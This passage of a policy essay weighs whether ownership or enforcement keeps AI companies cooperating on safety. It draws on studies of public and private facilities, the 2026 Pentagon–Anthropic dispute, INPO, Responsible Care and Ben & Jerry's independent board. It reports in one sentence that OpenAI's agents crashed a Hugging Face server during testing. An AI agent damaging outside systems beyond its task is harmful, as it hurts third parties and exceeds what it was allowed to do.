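Environmental law provides some of the best evidence on whether governments regulate their own property leniently. Some American power plants, hospitals and water utilities belong to governments and others to private owners, but they do similar work under the same rules. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared the two groups in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016).

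The study covered more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act, from 2000 to 2011, and more than 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act, from 2010 to 2013. Konisky and Teodoro controlled for other differences between the facilities, such as size, and compared how often each group broke the rules and how regulators responded.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
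|---|---|
| Out of compliance with the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely |
| High-priority Clean Air Act violation | 20% more likely |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more |
| Drinking-water monitoring violations | 29% more likely |
| Punitive sanction after a Clean Air Act violation | 1% less likely |
| Fine after a Clean Air Act violation | 20% less likely |
| Formal enforcement after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely |

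The largest gap, 29%, was in monitoring violations, which include failing to test the water or report the results. This is concerning because AI safety standards set similar testing and reporting duties for developers. The gaps in enforcement were mostly small, apart from fines.

Konisky and Teodoro's explanation is that compliance can be harder for a public body, because a city may have to raise water bills or taxes to pay for new equipment, and voters dislike both. They add that public bodies can fight a regulation through political channels more easily than private firms can, and that fines threaten them less because they have no shareholders to lose money and are unlikely to go out of business.

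Much of this doesn't carry over to a 5% stake in OpenAI. Governments fully owned the public plants in the study, and the plants' managers had no investors who wanted a higher share price. If a court fined OpenAI $1 billion, private shareholders would still bear most of it. The facilities also weren't assigned to public or private owners at random. A city may own a water system because no private company wanted it, for example, so unmeasured differences between the facilities could explain part of the gap.

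Sanders's 50% stake is closer to the study's conditions, and it could be worse in one respect, because a federal AI regulator would supervise companies that its own government half owned. Most of the public facilities in the study belonged to local governments, while the regulators worked for state or federal agencies. The commission's members would have fixed terms, and the president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect, which should help. But the Supreme Court has been weakening such protections since 2020, and without them a president could influence both the regulator and the owner.

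### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government has already put great pressure on a frontier company in which it owns no shares. Anthropic had a contract with the Defense Department, which used Claude on its classified networks. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and would not let a supplier add restrictions.

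In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to drop its conditions. Officials threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from military contracts, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel its cooperation. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as dangerous and the second as essential. He refused the day before the deadline. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, as the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* recounts, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation.

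By June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Mueller suggests that the June export controls on Anthropic's newest models could lead to government shareholdings, because companies find it hard to refuse a president who can hurt them in other ways.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, The Next Web reported. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain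 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Anthropic's competitors were more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. Musk's xAI had accepted them in February. Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, but OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI said its contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. It strengthened the wording a few days later, after critics complained that the limits depended too much on existing law. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia later signed agreements to supply the military too.

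Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to keep the same limits as Anthropic, and warned that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in. Microsoft supported Anthropic in court, but the companies still took the work.

Any company that accepted the Pentagon's terms could take over Anthropic's business, which raised the reward in the Hold or Skip game for skipping while a rival holds. The Pentagon had also added a penalty for holding. Few companies would hold under those conditions unless they cared a great deal about the limit itself.

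Ownership explains little about which companies gave in, because those that did were controlled in different ways. A charity controlled OpenAI, founders controlled xAI and Google, and Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had no controlling shareholder. Anthropic's trust may have made it easier to refuse, but Anthropic's founders did not yet have their special share, and Amodei and his colleagues might have refused under any charter. One company's refusal is not enough to show which explanation is right.

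The companies could also have faced legal trouble if they had formally agreed to refuse together. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that a group of lawyers in Washington had taken part in an illegal boycott by jointly refusing publicly funded criminal cases until the city raised their fees. The lawyers believed that higher fees would give poor defendants better representation, but this did not make the boycott legal. A joint limit on surveillance is easier to defend than a joint demand for money, but it would still have carried legal risk.

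A government shareholding might have softened the dispute slightly. At the offer price in November, a 5% stake in Anthropic was worth about $75 billion, so a designation that cut the company's value by 1% would have cost the government $750 million. That loss seems unlikely to have changed Hegseth's mind. A golden share would have strengthened his position, since he could have asked for a veto over the contract terms.

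The appeals court's reasoning may affect common standards more than the lost contracts do. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Several safety commitments call for developers to keep that same ability so that they can monitor a model, repair its safeguards or shut it down. If a developer follows such a standard, the military, potentially one of its largest customers, could consider it an unreliable supplier as a result.

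## How ownership affected safety cooperation in other industries

Frontier AI companies have made joint safety promises only since 2023, too recently to show how different kinds of owner keep them over decades. American nuclear utilities have inspected one another's plants since the early 1980s, and the American chemical industry has had a common safety programme since 1988. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's provides a precedent for a board that can overrule investors.

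### Hostages of each other

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors had written memos about the danger, but nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

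By the end of 1979, the US nuclear power industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards, inspect plants and share information about near misses. Every utility that ran a nuclear plant joined. Investors owned most of these utilities, but the federal government owned the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), Sacramento's utility was a local public district, and Dairyland Power in Wisconsin was a cooperative.

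The main study of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title refers to the utilities' fear that another serious accident at any plant could close every plant. INPO used that fear to put pressure on individual companies.

About every two years, INPO sends a team of some 20 people to each plant for two weeks. Many are engineers on loan from other utilities, who can recognize a badly run control room and take good ideas back to their own plants. INPO rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person. The chief executives also see one another's ratings at a closed annual meeting, so anyone whose plant scored badly has to sit among people whose businesses that plant endangers. Rees considered this embarrassment a powerful motive to improve.

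Insurance also gives utilities a financial reason to cooperate on safety. After Three Mile Island, they set up a mutual insurer that requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, also makes reactor owners share the cost of a large accident. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) puts the insurance that plants had to maintain at about $660 million. Most of this came from a pool, to which owners would contribute up to $5 million per reactor after a large accident at any plant in the country, including plants owned by other companies.

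A similar pool would change the Hold or Skip game. Suppose the two companies had to split the bill for any harm to outsiders, so that each skip cost both of them 2.5. If its rival held, a purely commercial company would earn 6 by holding and 4.5 by skipping. If its rival skipped, it would lose 1.5 by holding and 2 by skipping. It would hold either way, and it would also have a reason to pay for inspections of its rival. (With a hundred companies in the pool, each would pay only 1% of the damage it caused, so a pool that large needs inspections or some other penalty to keep its members careful.)

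INPO lacks the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) power to close a plant. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much that power matters. INPO had criticized the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that senior management was at fault, and the chief executive and the president soon left.

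American reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. The decline can't be attributed to INPO alone, since the NRC was also tightening its rules and operators were gaining experience. Cooper's *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics* lists the failure of voluntary self-regulation among the problems revealed by reviews of nuclear accidents. In 2002, after two decades of INPO inspections, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel.

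Ownership doesn't seem to explain which nuclear utilities struggled with safety. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a public body, shut down all its reactors in 1985 because of safety problems, and investor-owned Philadelphia Electric had to shut down its Peach Bottom plant in 1987. Both remained members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety organization.

### New owners, same inspectors

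Around 2000, utilities whose prices were regulated sold about half of America's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers that had to compete in wholesale markets. Some policymakers worried that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) tested how the sale of nuclear plants affected their safety, using a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at plants that were sold with the change at plants that were not. For example, if unplanned shutdowns fell by 0.5 a year at the plants that were sold and by 0.3 at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be a fall of 0.2 a year. Hausman found that safety improved on several measures after the sales, and that the plants also generated more electricity.

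The likely reason is that an unsafe plant often can't run. Hausman (2014) explained in a London School of Economics article that managers in a competitive market want to avoid incidents that lead to costly shutdowns. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $50 per megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million in revenue each day it is shut down.

The improvement may have been smaller than Hausman estimated. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods of research like Hausman's, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). But even Lei and Tsai's figures show no sign that owners with a stronger profit motive ran less safe plants.

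The study is useful here because ownership changed while INPO and the NRC stayed in place. Its result should apply to AI only where an unsafe product stops earning money. OpenAI resumed testing three days after an attack by its agents crashed one of Hugging Face's servers, a much shorter interruption than a reactor's owner would face after a serious incident.

### What AI companies lack

In 1979 most utilities were the only electricity supplier in their regions, and state regulators set their prices to cover their costs. A utility could therefore tell another about a faulty valve without losing customers, and its own customers usually paid for safety improvements. By contrast, OpenAI and Google compete for customers, so OpenAI would be helping a competitor if it helped Google fix a flaw.

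The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) survived competition among its members. The companies that bought reactors around 2000 had to compete on price, but they stayed in INPO. They all sold identical electricity, so no utility could lose customers by revealing how to make a better product. By contrast, an AI company's warnings about a new model can help its rivals compete.

Reactors also change slowly, so an inspector can use the same knowledge for years, while methods for testing AI models need updating every few months. Utilities had already seen the kind of accident they were trying to prevent. Many people at AI companies fear a disaster, but others in the industry doubt that one will happen.

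The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI is probably the regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every commercial reactor and can close one that fails an inspection. The American government effectively took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, but through export controls rather than an industry inspector's findings. The White House accord has no penalties, and AI companies have no common insurer that could demand good safety ratings.

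The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could create some of these conditions. It could send engineers from one company to inspect another, though the inspections would need strict rules on trade secrets, and it could show the ratings to every chief executive. INPO keeps its ratings from the public, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had provided voluntarily. AI companies that fear lawsuits over their near misses would probably want similar protection.

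### Responsible Care without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the main American chemical trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. Chemical companies feared stricter laws and public anger, much as nuclear companies had after Three Mile Island.

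But members risked little by ignoring the codes. In the programme's early years, companies assessed their own progress and did not need an outside inspector to check it, and the association did not expel anyone for breaking the codes.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data from 1987 to 1996 on roughly 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. American plants must report their toxic releases to the government, so the researchers could compare members with companies that had never joined. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

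Members polluted more than non-members before they joined. King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made them improve faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. They concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

Later research partly supports this conclusion. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that participation raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Yet in a separate study of accidents, they found that participation reduced the likelihood of an accident by nearly 70%. Companies may have taken the codes more seriously for accidents because accidents could damage their own plants, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

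Penalties may also affect which companies join. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four industry programmes in 2003 and found that more polluting firms tended to join unless a programme had a credible threat of expulsion. Responsible Care began requiring outside certification in the mid-2000s, so King and Lenox's results describe the programme before that change.

Chemical companies resemble AI companies more than utilities do in that they compete directly and guard trade secrets. The accident study is the better guide to disasters that would also ruin the company responsible, and the pollution studies to harms that fall on outsiders. But King and Lenox's study would be very hard to repeat for AI, because no law requires AI companies to report anything as easy to compare as pounds of a toxic chemical, and with about ten frontier companies there would be almost no non-members. The research also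 provides little evidence about ownership, since it compares members with non-members rather than different kinds of owners.

### The board that Unilever could not dismiss

Ben & Jerry's sold ice cream and campaigned for progressive causes. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed to protect its social mission with an independent board. Fried and Reiter (2026) describe the arrangement in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Nine of the board's eleven seats were reserved for independent directors. These directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove one of their members. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and could block uses of the brand that it reasonably considered harmful to the brand's integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

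The arrangement lasted about twenty years without open conflict. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Vermont in 2008 after the directors objected.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's board decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and the company announced that it would not renew the licence of the businessman who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Its owner, Unilever, had objected. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion. In June 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under Hebrew and Arabic names.

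Two lawsuits followed. Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, and then spun off its ice cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company in 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that made the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct.

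In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. The judge found that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, including over who sits on the board (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). The directors could still challenge the new eligibility rules. Days later the company named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026).

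Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen wants Magnum to sell the brand to more socially minded investors. *They ain't got no soul* (Fortune, 2026) reports that his campaign had gathered more than 200,000 signatures by August, and *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) reports that it was still going in December.

### Can mission guardians do too much?

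Fried and Reiter call directors like these "self-appointed mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can overrule investors to protect a company's purpose. A company can pay a manager for raising profits, but nobody can measure benefit to humanity well enough to reward a guardian for it. If investors can't dismiss the guardians either, they are accountable only to themselves.

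Most critics, including Weiss, expect guardians to be too weak. Fried and Reiter think guardians can also do too much, harming both the investors and the mission. They see this pattern at OpenAI in November 2023, when the failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman endangered the whole company. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who were reportedly among the most concerned about safety, later left OpenAI to start competing companies.

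Some foundations have controlled large companies for decades without such trouble. A charitable trust has about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter don't find these examples reassuring for AI investors. Hershey's trust exists to fund a school and Novo Nordisk's foundation pays for medical research, so both need their companies to make money, whereas the OpenAI Foundation may have to give up profits to fulfil its mission.

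This part of the argument applies best when a guardian restrains only its own company, because, as Fried and Reiter point out, companies without guardians will take the opportunities it gives up. A standard that binds all the companies would cost OpenAI's investors less and protect the public more, so it should also cause less conflict between investors and guardians.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the kill switch

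Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk, because the Foundation's directors still choose their successors and appoint the company's board. The one power they found that other investors have is to remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months, which takes two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation. The Foundation then chooses the replacements. On the October 2025 shareholdings, the other investors could not have reached two-thirds without Microsoft, which held 27 of the 74 percentage points outside the Foundation. The rest held 47, or just under 64% of that total.

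Another crisis at OpenAI seems unlikely soon, because its rivals have caught up. Holding back OpenAI alone would now achieve less, and engineers can take an abandoned project to another company. The danger is that later directors will have different priorities, as happened at Ben & Jerry's. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Fried as saying that a governance structure has to work for successors "who are not as congenial".

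Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure because a supermajority of shareholders could end the trust's power. They call this a "kill switch" and think trustees will behave more reasonably if they know it exists. In their shorter summary of the argument, they expect any future companies with guardians to copy it.

However, Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, before Anthropic's prospectus. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders now need only the employees' help to remove the trust, outside investors can no longer use the kill switch and have no veto. A trustee who wants Anthropic to accept an expensive safety standard then has less to fear from investors than Fried and Reiter assumed, but still needs the support of the founders or the staff.

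### Who was to blame at Ben & Jerry's?

Two failures are not much evidence for a general rule, and Fried and Reiter accept that guardians might work well for decades or even indefinitely. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they describe. Their estimate of the damage is uncertain. Unilever published disappointing results around the time of the 2021 announcement, so the announcement can't explain the whole fall in its share price. Its chief executive retired after both the dispute and a failed attempt to buy GSK's consumer-health business.

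Others blame the owners. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues that the two-level structure exposed Ben & Jerry's mission to a parent company that nobody could restrain. A commentary in Fortune (2026) attributes a roughly 25% fall in Magnum's shares to the owners' treatment of the brand, though shares fall for many reasons. *Response* (2025), an article on companies under nonprofit control, raises the concern that outside investors can compromise a company's mission when the company has broad social goals and depends on their money.

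The later events at Ben & Jerry's fit Weiss's theory at least as well as Fried and Reiter's. Unilever controlled the money and sold the rights that the directors wanted to withhold, and its successor changed the rules to remove the directors. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of that change is disputed, and that everybody had treated the directors as unaccountable for more than four years. Both accounts can be true, since the directors had enough power to start an expensive fight but not to win it.

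It is also unclear whether OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman over safety. The company's safety committee twice asked for delays, which suggests that overseers can sometimes slow a company down without a revolt.

### Owners or enforcement?

| Case | Owners | What could happen to a company that broke its promise | Did cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Investors, public bodies and cooperatives | Pressure from other utilities, costlier insurance, closure by the regulator | Yes, including after about half the reactors changed owners |
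| Responsible Care before outside certification | Mostly private companies | Very little | Companies stayed in, but cut pollution no faster than non-members |
| Ben & Jerry's | Unilever, then Magnum | A lawsuit, though the directors had limited rights to bring one | For about 20 years, until a costly disagreement |

Enforcement explains the difference between INPO and Responsible Care better than ownership does. Both programmes followed a major accident, and both industries feared for their reputations, so a shared scare was evidently not enough to make cooperation work. However, chemical companies were far more numerous and faced stiffer competition, which would have made cooperation harder even with penalties. The sale of the reactors avoids that problem because the owners changed while the industry and the inspectors stayed the same. Safety did not get worse after the sale.

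Ownership mattered more at Ben & Jerry's, since the dispute was about whether an owner had to obey a board with a different purpose. But the outcome depended on who could enforce the merger agreement. The OpenAI Foundation is better placed than Ben & Jerry's directors were, because California's attorney general can take OpenAI to court over its safety promises. Anthropic's trustees can sue to enforce their own trust agreement. Neither power helps a competitor if OpenAI or Anthropic breaks a promise to that competitor.

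Ownership could affect whether companies accept enforcement. A controlling founder can keep a company out of a voluntary inspection scheme, or withdraw it after a bad rating. A nuclear utility that left the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations would risk losing its insurance, whoever its owners were. If the insurers or largest customers of AI companies imposed a similar condition, Mark Zuckerberg could still use his 61% of the votes to take Meta out of the scheme, but Meta would risk losing its insurance or those customers.
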